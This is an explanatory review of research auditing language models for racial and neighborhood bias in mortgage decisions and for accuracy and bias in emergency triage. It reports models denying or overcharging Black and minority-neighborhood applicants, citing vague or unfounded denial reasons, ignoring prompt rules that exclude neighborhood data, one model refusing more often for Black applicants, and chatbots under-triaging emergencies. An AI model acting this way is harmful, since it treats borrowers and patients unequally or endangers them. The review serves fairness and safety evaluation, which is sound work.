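For decades, lenders have judged loan applications with software that does not process written text. A statistical model calculates a credit score from a person's payment records, and an automated underwriting system then weighs that score along with income, debts and property value. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that race-blind underwriting systems approve minority applicants less often because those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage. They also found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial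 gap in lenders' denials.

Lenders are adopting language models quickly, but mostly for work other than deciding loans. Celent, a research firm, surveyed 106 US banks, credit unions and consumer finance companies in August 2025 and found that about two-thirds had generative AI in production or development. According to Zest AI's *Financial Institutions Race to Adopt Generative AI in Lending*, 83% planned to raise their budgets for it in 2026. Zest AI sells lending software and paid for the survey, and neither figure shows how many lenders let a model judge applicants. According to McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, institutions have made the most progress with summarizing large volumes of data, while most are still trying out applications such as early-warning systems and credit decisions.

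Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, acknowledge that giving loan decisions directly to a language model is not standard practice. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, write that language models usually predict credit risk from tabular data less well than established models do. They see more promise in hybrid systems, where a language model extracts information from text and a conventional model uses it.

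The audits below therefore test a use that lenders could adopt but that is not yet common. They are still relevant to hybrid systems, because a biased summary can influence an underwriter who never sees the model's recommendation on the loan.

### Race in real mortgage applications

A paired audit submits the same case twice, with one personal attribute changed, and compares the outcomes. Economists developed the method by sending employers matched résumés under different names. It works even better on a language model because the model has no memory of the first application when it receives the second.

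In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to approve or deny loans and choose interest rates. They used 1,000 real applications from 2022 that lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They labeled each version once as "Black" and once as "White", which made 6,000 prompts.

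The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with the same file. Raising the credit score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the label "Black" had about the same effect as a score 120 points lower (8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61). The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points.

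Tests of seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave mixed results on approvals. One Llama model approved everyone, and two other models showed no significant racial gap, but all eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus often refused to answer when the applicant was Black, and when it did answer, its approval gap was 9.8 points. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

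Lenders would rarely tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested less direct signals of race on GPT-4 Turbo. Names that people strongly associate with Black Americans lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Replacing a state's least Black city with its most Black city raised rates by 0.06 points but had no significant effect on approvals. These effects are much smaller than those of stating race directly, but lenders can hardly avoid having names and addresses in their files.

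To see whether the model could have been picking up a real difference in risk, Bowen and colleagues checked 1,000 approved loans with known credit scores and repayment records. They found no significant difference in delinquency between Black and white borrowers. After adjustment for credit risk, the model's interest rates still showed a racial gap when the prompt included race, but no significant gap when it was left out.

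The evidence on repayment is weak. Slides that Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title give a risk-adjusted delinquency rate 2.5 points lower for Black borrowers, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −11 to +6 points, which is wide compared with the overall delinquency rate of roughly 10%. The sample is too small to rule out a difference in either direction. Even if race does predict repayment, a US lender may not legally use it as a measure of risk.

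### One sentence against bias

Bowen and colleagues then repeated the main test with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" added before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A sentence telling the model to comply with fair-lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap but only 30% of the rate gap.

This is an impressive effect for a nine-word sentence, but the sentence also lowered the interest rates recommended to white applicants by about 0.11 points, so it did more than remove a penalty. The researchers tested it on only one model and only with race stated openly. A model can easily connect "no bias" with a line that reads "Race: Black", but the test doesn't show whether it would make the same connection with a name or a city.

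Cook and Kazinnik doubt that such instructions solve the problem, because a prompt may hide a bias that remains in the model. They tested five open models with a very short prompt about a Black or white man asking for a loan, and found large differences by race. At low credit scores, Mistral-7B set higher interest rates for Black applicants, but its confidence in approving them was also higher. Cook and Kazinnik reduced the gaps by about a third on average by adjusting the models' internal activity rather than the prompt.

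### The same applicant in another neighborhood

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of instructions against bias in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took real applications from 2023 that lenders had denied, all for homes in neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They matched each neighborhood with a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan area, then submitted the application twice, once with each neighborhood's data.

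The audit covered 8,373 pairs of applications in five states. The two applications in each pair differed only in the neighborhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of the neighborhood's population. The applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. Four models judged both applications in each pair under four versions of the instructions, for a total of 267,936 decisions.

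Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, averaging 12 points across the 15 combinations of state and group. For applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, it denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighborhood. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version trained further on financial material, had an average gap of 8.8 points, so specialist training did not eliminate the gap. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 4.1 points, and Mistral-7B's was 0.6.

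Agarwal and colleagues tried three additional instructions. The mildest, to make fair decisions that complied with the law, raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 percentage points. The table shows the average gaps under the other two, also in percentage points.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to disregard the neighborhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
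| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The instruction in the middle column is the most relevant to rule-bound decisions. It named the neighborhood's characteristics and said they must not influence the decision, much as the lender's rubric in the hardship experiment excludes personal stories. The instruction halved the gap in one model and made little difference in the other two. Putting an exclusion rule in the prompt evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

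The denial reasons differed too. The models had to choose from nine standard codes, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the codes in pairs where both versions were denied. The version with the minority neighborhood usually received more codes. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B cited inadequate collateral in 39.7% of these denials, against 25.4% for the white neighborhood, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. The finance model more often cited credit history, although the prompt contained no information about it.

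Mistral's approval rates were nearly even, but it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of denials for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, compared with 7.7% for their white counterparts. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this disparity. It matters because "Other" doesn't tell applicants what to fix, and because the law sets requirements for notices of refusal.

These numbers may not apply directly to a bank. The models were small, and the prompts lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, which may have made the neighborhood seem more informative. The researchers also used a chat format that differed from the one each model was trained on. This may have especially weakened the instructions against bias, because they were in the system prompt.

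The audit's description of neighborhood as a proxy for race also needs some qualification, because the prompt stated the minority percentage outright, which is a much stronger hint than an address. Neighborhood income could also differ slightly within a pair, so racial composition may not explain every changed decision. But a small difference in income seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

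### Even decisions, uneven internals

Tripathy and Buckmann found almost no bias in decisions when they changed only the applicant's name. They tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications that included credit scores. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names.

The decision differed in 22 pairs. Only the white name was approved in 12 of them, and only the Black name in 10. The flip rate was about 1.5%, but the approval rates differed by 0.13 percentage points (2 ÷ 1,500). Chance could easily produce a 12-to-10 split. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two sets of names evenly.

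Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside Gemma. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. At each layer, they subtracted the average list for white names from the average list for Black names. The difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Even at its largest, it was about 1% of the size of the full list, but it was much larger than the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group.

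To test whether this difference could affect a decision, the researchers multiplied it and added it back while the model processed an application. In 32 approved applications with white names, a strong enough push in the "Black" direction at the middle layers turned nearly every approval into a denial. A push in the "white" direction did not turn denials for Black names into approvals. In Qwen, the asymmetry was reversed, with the strongest effects on applications with Black names.

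These interventions multiplied the difference by as much as 40, far more than a name does in ordinary use. The experiment shows that the model contains race-related information that can change a decision when artificially amplified, not that the model secretly uses this information against applicants. The practical lesson is that results from one prompt may not carry over to another, so a lender that changes its prompt should repeat the audit.

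### Names in AgentFairBench

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent pattern by race or gender in lending. The researchers wrote 12 loan profiles and gave each one names from six groups (Black, Hispanic and white men and women). Claude Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to approve each loan and assigned an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5.

Their most useful contribution may be a correction to their own first draft. They had measured the spread between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores, then compared it with the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which looked like bias. But six random draws naturally spread out more than two. For a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between two draws is 1.128σ, while the expected range of six is 2.534σ:

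2.534σ ÷ 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

Nearly all of the apparent bias therefore came from comparing six results with two. After the correction, the spread in Haiku's lending scores was smaller than random variation alone would produce. Llama had one unusually wide spread, but no group consistently did better or worse across profiles.

One version of the prompt told the model to "apply the stated criteria uniformly" and use only the information in the profile. The prompt stated no criteria, so this version did not test rule-following. Morla and colleagues included the sentence to match the length of another instruction, which asked the model to reason step by step. Neither model showed a consistent lending bias without the sentence, so it had no consistent bias to correct.

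The evidence that Haiku is unbiased is moderately good. The researchers calculated that their design would detect a large shift against one group about nine times in ten, but a medium shift only about half the time. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56% of them and still showed no consistent pattern of bias.

### Why a neighborhood might matter when a story does not

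A desperate letter barely changed approval rates in the hardship experiment, but two background figures changed one model's denial rate by 12 percentage points in the neighborhood audit. Several explanations for the difference are plausible, and researchers have only partly tested some of them.

The most obvious difference is that the hardship files came with numerical limits that settled each case, while none of the four mortgage studies gave the model a rule for approving a loan. A model without a threshold has to supply its own standard, so a small influence can decide a close case. Bowen and colleagues found wider racial gaps among weaker applicants, which fits this explanation. Repeating the neighborhood audit with a written rubric that determines each answer would be a decisive test, but none of these studies did that.

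A second possibility is that the form of the information matters. A letter looks like a plea, while a minority percentage listed beside income and debt looks like another credit factor. Chun and Elkins tested half of this idea by putting the story among the case facts, with no rule against using it, and found no clear effect. Nobody has tested the other half by putting a neighborhood's racial makeup in a letter.

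The content of the information probably matters more. Race and neighborhood are correlated with income, wealth and past lending decisions in the text models learn from, so a model may treat them as clues about risk. A plea for compassion offers no such clue. The finance model's negative statements about a credit history it had never seen look very much like guesses based on the neighborhood. If this is right, adding a real credit score should shrink the gap, an experiment Agarwal and colleagues propose for future work. A credit score is unlikely to remove every gap, because GPT-4 Turbo penalized applicants labeled Black even though every file included one.

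Developers may also have addressed bias based on names better than bias based on neighborhoods. Researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B for both. It treated Black and white names evenly in Tripathy and Buckmann's applications and showed no consistent pattern in the loan cases of *AgentFairBench*, but it had the largest gap in the neighborhood audit. This comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts differed in many other ways, including whether they contained credit information.

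Finally, a hardship letter is a request for leniency, whereas neighborhood information makes the model stricter. A model acting as an underwriter may be more easily swayed toward caution than toward leniency. None of these experiments tested that directly. A simple test would compare a letter in which the applicant pleads for approval with one in which the applicant casually reveals a new financial risk, under rules that exclude both letters from the decision.

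### When the rules admit hardship

The lender in the hardship experiment ignores personal stories completely. Actual US lending rules are less absolute, and a model that ignores every story could go wrong under two of them.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to discriminate by race. It also requires a lender that uses credit history to consider, at the applicant's request, information from the applicant that tends to show the history does not accurately reflect their creditworthiness.

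Suppose the applicant with a score of 672 writes that two missed payments belonged to a former spouse, and encloses the divorce decree and account records. The letter may also describe sleepless nights and a fear of losing the home. The lender has to consider the evidence about the payments, but the regulation gives no weight to the distress itself. A model that treats the whole letter as inadmissible would ignore the evidence along with the distress.

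The duty covers only information about credit history, applies only when the applicant asks, and requires the lender to consider the information, not to approve the loan. The lender could look at the records and still refuse because the score is below 680. But somebody has to look at them, which is impossible if the system discards every letter or is an older scoring model with no place for one. A language model could help by finding the one relevant sentence in a three-page letter and passing it to an underwriter.

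Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, goes further. Its Selling Guide has long recognized "extenuating circumstances", which are one-time events beyond the borrower's control that cause a sudden, significant and prolonged loss of income or a catastrophic increase in financial obligations. A borrower normally has to wait seven years after a foreclosure to qualify for a new loan, but extenuating circumstances can reduce the wait to three years, subject to further conditions.

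The lender must substantiate the claim with documents such as a layoff notice, medical bills or a divorce decree, and with a letter from the borrower explaining how the documents relate to the default. This hardship letter is required evidence, but it is not enough by itself.

A documented layoff could therefore reverse the decision for a borrower whose foreclosure was four years ago. The same borrower would have to wait another three years if they sent an equally moving letter without documents. The allowance would not help a borrower with no foreclosure, such as the applicant whose only problem is a score eight points too low.

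This suggests a positive control that the mortgage audits lack. A tester could give a model the foreclosure rule and submit the same letter with and without the layoff notice. The notice should change the decision, so a model that denied both files would be ignoring evidence the rule allows. The loan cases in the hardship experiment could not reveal this mistake because their rules contained no such exception.

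### What borrowers' own words predict

A borrower's letter may also be statistically informative, even when no rule gives it weight. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies Prosper, an American website where individuals lent money to strangers. Borrowers gave their financial details and could describe their situation in their own words. The data cover 231,144 loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008. Lenders funded 19,484 of them, and about 35% of those loans defaulted.

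Cong and colleagues trained models to judge these loans with and without the descriptions. The descriptions added useful information about loan quality to the financial data, consistent with earlier research on the same website. Lenders generally favored longer, more formal descriptions with fewer errors, but borrowers with low credit ratings did better when they wrote less formally, and those with medium ratings did better with more spelling mistakes. Lenders may have taken plain or clumsy writing as a sign of sincerity, though the correlation alone does not establish this.

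The researchers then had ChatGPT rewrite the old descriptions as a borrower might ask it to. People who read the new versions thought they were better written and were more willing to lend. But the descriptions became more alike and predicted repayment less well. In a simulation where lenders kept their old habits, the share of bad loans that they funded rose by 8.3 percentage points, more than doubling. Their return on investment fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. When the simulated lenders adapted by relying more on financial data, the return recovered to 20.6%.

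These are estimates of what would have happened if borrowers had used ChatGPT, not observations of borrowers who did. The loans also date from the run-up to a financial crisis, and Prosper no longer uses such descriptions. The direction of the result is still plausible, because if everyone can produce a fluent, sincere-sounding letter in seconds, fluency and apparent sincerity reveal less about the writer.

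The fact that an applicant's description helps predict repayment does not by itself make it admissible. Spelling and vocabulary partly reflect education and income, so a lender that let a model score them could penalize people for their schooling while believing it had measured their reliability. Fannie Mae's approach avoids most of this problem because it depends on an event the lender can verify, such as a layoff. The lender still has to see the layoff notice, even if the applicant used a chatbot to improve the letter explaining it.

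## Emergency triage: accuracy, distress and non-clinical details

Unlike a mortgage lender, who can wait for a layoff notice before considering hardship, a triage nurse has a few minutes to decide how long a patient can safely wait, and the patient's distress may be part of the evidence. About 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) for this decision, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The scale runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5.

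### The Emergency Severity Index step by step

The nurse works through four questions in order. The sickest patients need only the first one or two.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? | If yes, level 1 |
| B | Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or in severe pain or distress? | If yes, level 2 |
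| C | How many kinds of resources will the patient need? | Two or more, level 3; one, level 4; none, level 5 |
| D | Are the vital signs high-risk? (For adults, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or oxygen saturation below 92%) | If yes, reconsider the level |

A resource is a type of test or treatment, such as laboratory work, imaging or intravenous fluids. Two blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. A physical examination or a prescription refill does not count as a resource.

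One of the handbook's patients is a 28-year-old woman with pain across her abdomen, whose last period was eight weeks ago. She doesn't need immediate lifesaving treatment, so the nurse moves past step A. If nothing at step B seems alarming, the nurse estimates at step C how many resources her care will need. Blood tests and an ultrasound would count as two, which puts her provisionally at level 3. At step D, the nurse finds a heart rate of 120, a breathing rate of 22 and a blood pressure of 92/50. These signs could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, so the nurse raises her to level 2.

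An experienced nurse might have stopped at step B, because the handbook lists a possible ectopic pregnancy as a high-risk situation. Under the triage rules in the hardship experiment, however, this woman might have to wait, because priority requires a heart rate above 120 and hers is exactly 120. If she was alert and her oxygen level was normal, she would meet none of the other conditions either.

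Under the ESI, nurses should disregard how the patient arrived, whether the patient will probably go home the same day, and how crowded the department is. The association says that crowding has led nurses to assign levels based on bed availability instead of the patient's condition, and it removed wording from the fifth edition to discourage this.

### Distress can count toward level 2

Severe pain or distress can put a patient at level 2, and the distress may be psychological as well as physical. The handbook's examples include acute grief, the loss of a pregnancy, suicidal thoughts and the aftermath of sexual or domestic violence.

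The nurse has to judge severe distress by "patient report, corroborated with clinical observation." Anyone who rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or higher is a candidate for level 2. But a patient with an injured ankle and a pain score of 10 can usually wait with ice and painkillers, as long as the nerves and blood supply are intact. A patient with the same score from a kidney stone, cancer or a sickle cell crisis should get level 2.

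The experimental rules are stricter than this. They discount distress without an objective finding, and they do not include severe pain among the grounds for priority. Suppose a man with a kidney stone is bent double and sweating, but has a heart rate of 95, an oxygen saturation of 98% and a clear mind. He belongs at level 2 under the ESI, but the correct answer under Chun and Elkins's rules is "wait".

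Their near-zero drift in triage is therefore evidence that models can obey a rule against using distress, but not that such a rule would be safe in a hospital. A model trained on rules like these might learn to discount distress in general, which would lead it to under-rate patients like this man. This is conjecture, since the hardship experiment tested existing models and did not train any.

A language model can't observe the patient, so it relies on someone to record how the patient looks. A tester could keep the patient's own words the same and change only the nurse's note. If the patient reports severe flank pain, the note "bent double, pale and sweating" should lead the model to assign level 2, while "chatting comfortably on the phone" should at least lower its confidence in that level.

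### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage assigns a patient a less urgent level than their condition requires, and over-triage assigns a more urgent one. An under-triaged patient may deteriorate in the waiting room. Over-triage usually doesn't harm the patient, but it takes a bed, a monitor and staff time away from others. A nurse who rated everyone at level 2 would never under-triage a level 2 patient, but couldn't use the ratings to identify the sickest patients.

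People often make both mistakes. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits that classified 32.2% of them as mistriaged. Only 3.3% of visits were under-triaged, so about nine in ten errors were over-triage. The ESI handbook cites studies that put nurses' overall accuracy at 59%, and research suggesting about 43% at step B, which takes distress into account. The figures differ partly because researchers define the correct triage level differently.

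### Accuracy on completed records

In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on three sets of cases, first with a plain prompt and then with 40 similar past patients and their triage levels added.

| Cases | Source of the correct level | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, with similar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases from an earlier ESI handbook | Handbook | 78.7% | 82.0% |
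| 580 patients at a Korean hospital | Three experts, in hindsight | 52.0% | 71.8% |
| 1,000 patients in a US hospital database | Triage nurse at the time | 56.8% | 67.8% |

The first row probably overstates GPT-4o's accuracy, because the teaching cases are complete and unambiguous and the model may have seen them in training. The last row may understate it, because any disagreement with the nurse counts as an error, even where the nurse was wrong. The Korean result is the most informative of the three. Adding examples raised accuracy by almost 20 points, even though they came from a different hospital, which suggests that the model mainly had trouble applying the levels as hospitals do.

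GPT-4o also assigned level 1 less often than nurses did. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in two newer tools tested on 10,030 cases from US hospital records. One used a language model with a prompt, and the other added rules to the prompt.

| Result | Prompt only | Prompt with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
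| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated less urgent | 67.1% | 85.1% |

When the prompt-only tool missed a level 1 patient, it nearly always assigned level 2, which still brings fast care. The tool with added rules placed 45.1% of all level 1 patients at level 3 or below, which is far more dangerous.

The rules did make the tool more consistent. When Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each, the tool with rules gave each case the same level in all 20 runs, whereas the prompt-only tool gave its most common answer 85% of the time. A hospital that tested only for consistency would have chosen the worse tool. The study tested only one set of rules, and a better one might have helped, but writing rules into a prompt does not guarantee more accurate triage.

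### Conversations and the first complaint

These tests gave the model a finished record, but a triage nurse collects the facts by talking to the patient. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, by showing them conversations in five stages. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations, most of them from patient records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

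The researchers measured agreement with the correct level by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The penalty for an error grows with the square of its distance from the correct level, so mistaking level 1 for level 5 is penalized 16 times as heavily as mistaking it for level 2. With complete records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. With conversations, every model scored lower at every stage, and scores hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint.

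Deleting those four turns changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first stage, and the effect lasted. Deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. When Srirag and colleagues moved the opening turns to the end, scores returned to normal once the models reached them. The models therefore seem to have relied on the complaint wherever it appeared, rather than on whatever came first.

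The models could find the later evidence when asked. In the simulated level 1 cases, Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in the turns after the complaint, compared with 1.8 in level 5 cases. But this evidence did not improve the rating. Srirag and colleagues tracked the surprisal of the correct level, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Over the conversation, average surprisal rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 in the four open models. The typical probability of the correct answer therefore fell to between about a half (e^−0.74 = 0.48) and a sixth (e^−1.82 = 0.16) of its starting value.

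Three clinicians then judged 50 of the simulated conversations, deciding for themselves when they had heard enough. They waited longer than most of the models and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained the necessary facts. However, the conversations were probably tidier than real ones, since nurses in real emergency departments are much less accurate than these clinicians were.

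This weakness looks more serious for triage than any effect of an emotional plea. The 28-year-old complains of a stomach ache, and the nurse discovers the emergency only by asking about her last period and taking her pulse. A model that had settled on level 3 after the patient's first sentence could miss both findings.

### Ranking patients in pairs

The ESI gives many patients the same level, so a department with nine people at level 3 still has to decide whom to see first. One method is to have a model compare them two at a time and combine the answers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such comparisons are consistent enough to produce a meaningful order.

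A model might put patient A before B, B before C, and C before A. No ranking can satisfy all three answers. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, measures how often such circles occur:

ζ = 1 − T ÷ T_max

Here T is the number of circular groups of three, and T_max is the largest number possible. Five patients form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be circular. If one is circular, ζ is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

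A model whose rankings contain no circles can still rank the same patients differently on another run. Kendall's τ measures how closely two runs agree. It is the number of pairs of patients that the runs put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five patients make ten pairs, so if two runs disagree on two pairs, τ is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

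Pokharel and colleagues tested how a Llama, a Qwen and a DeepSeek model prioritized emergency patients and people who needed homelessness services. Llama always produced the fewest circular rankings (A above B, B above C, but C above A), while Qwen's rankings were the most consistent from run to run. A hospital could therefore choose a different model depending on which kind of consistency it checked. Neither measure shows whether the sickest patient comes first, and a model with a steady bias could score perfectly on both.

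### Sex and race in triage records

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a patient's sex or race changed the urgency rating. They made 12 otherwise identical versions of each record, covering two sexes and six racial groups, and gave them to seven models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o mini showed one of the largest gaps, with an average level of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

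Several of these models rated white men among the least urgent, which is surprising because the ESI handbook cites studies in which nurses gave Black and Hispanic patients less urgent levels than white patients. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when aligning the models, but they did not test this.

Their results on asking a model to reason step by step are mixed, although they conclude that it consistently reduces the bias. In GPT-4o, the combined effect of sex and race was statistically significant only with step-by-step reasoning.

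Removing race from the record given to the model is a sensible precaution, because race should not affect priority. Removing sex would be riskier, because some conditions occur in only one sex or cause different symptoms in men and women. If the record omitted that the 28-year-old was a woman, the model would have little basis for flagging a possible ectopic pregnancy.

### Tools for nurses and tools for patients

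A triage nurse who uses a model has measured the vital signs, can see the patient and can overrule the model. Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot at home usually has no vital signs to report and may act on the reply without asking anyone else. Tone also matters more at home, because the wording of the message is the chatbot's only evidence of distress.

There is little evidence that hospitals let language models set ESI levels. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 publication from Johns Hopkins Medicine to show that triage AI is already in use, but that system was probably a conventional predictive model at the time. The tools that Heerschap and colleagues evaluated before deployment advise patients directly and write a summary for clinicians that includes an ESI level.

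OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, on January 7, 2026. Accounts of its early reach differ. The medical news site doctors.net.uk reported in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* that a small group of early users had access, with none yet in the European Union, Switzerland or the UK. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) write in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it has reached millions of people.

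### Emotional and uncertain wording

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on the same reworded cases. After excluding cases in which gender was medically relevant, the researchers used GPT-4o to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the description more emotional and colloquial, or add hesitation and worry. The models and physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral.

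On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Emotional wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine, started with the lowest accuracy but never lost more than 3.6 points. The models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording tended to increase this. Emotional messages therefore usually led to over-triage, although Qwen also missed more patients who needed care under some rewordings.

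Emotional wording might have changed the medical facts of a case, since severe distress can be a legitimate reason for urgency. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after rewording. The table shows the average change in accuracy across all four kinds of rewording.

| Decision-maker | Change in accuracy (points) |
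|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The DeepSeek figure doesn't match its three components, which average −10.9, so one of the four numbers is probably a misprint. The physicians' steadiness is also partly a result of case selection, because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians were steady. The models' losses are more informative, since they show that two of the five models changed many recommendations on cases where physicians saw no reason to.

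*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had earlier found that models changed treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when gender or language style changed. It drew partly on the same patient questions, so it is only partly independent support.

These results contrast with the near-zero drift in the hardship experiment, probably because the models here, as in FRAGILE, had no written limits to apply. Most real messages to a health chatbot also come without such limits.

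### Relatives who play down symptoms

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians. They ran each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

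Physicians considered two neighboring answers reasonable in half of the cases. In these cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a relative's remark and in 32 of 240 with one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give a ratio of only about 4.5, and the published one is presumably higher because it comes from comparing versions of the same case.

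The effect is real but less alarming than it looks from the ratio, because 30 of the 32 shifts stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. All the remarks minimized the symptoms, but only 21 of the 40 shifts across both groups were toward less urgent care. The remarks may have mainly made the recommendations less consistent, rather than less urgent. They had no significant effect in cases with one correct answer, which fits the hardship experiment, where the largest drift was in a student's case that was open to interpretation.

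A relative's opinion that the problem isn't serious should carry little weight, but a relative's report that "he has been this confused for years" is evidence, because the ESI assigns level 2 for new confusion.

Race, sex and obstacles to care, such as lack of insurance, had no significant effects. The race result is only weak reassurance, because the data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

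Medical facts can be irrelevant too. In one case, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line message in all 16 versions without lab results, but in none of the 16 with normal lab results. Normal lab results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, and a triage nurse following the ESI would place an actively suicidal patient at level 2 whatever the results were.

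### The disputed rate of missed emergencies

The study became known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. All 64 came from four case descriptions covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool missed none of 128. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, though the asthma errors are still a concern.

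The answer format also affects the under-triage rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran one version of each of the 60 cases on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency descriptions, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered the same message with a single letter.

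Every free-text failure was advice to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no same-day option, so the graders counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared, which a one-letter answer can't express. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they have not shown that its errors came from the format. But a hospital or regulator that relied on one format could badly misjudge a tool.

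Newer general chatbots still differ considerably in safety. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. Over-triage was similar for all three, at 5% to 7%, so ChatGPT-5.5's lower under-triage rate did not come from sending more people to hospital unnecessarily.

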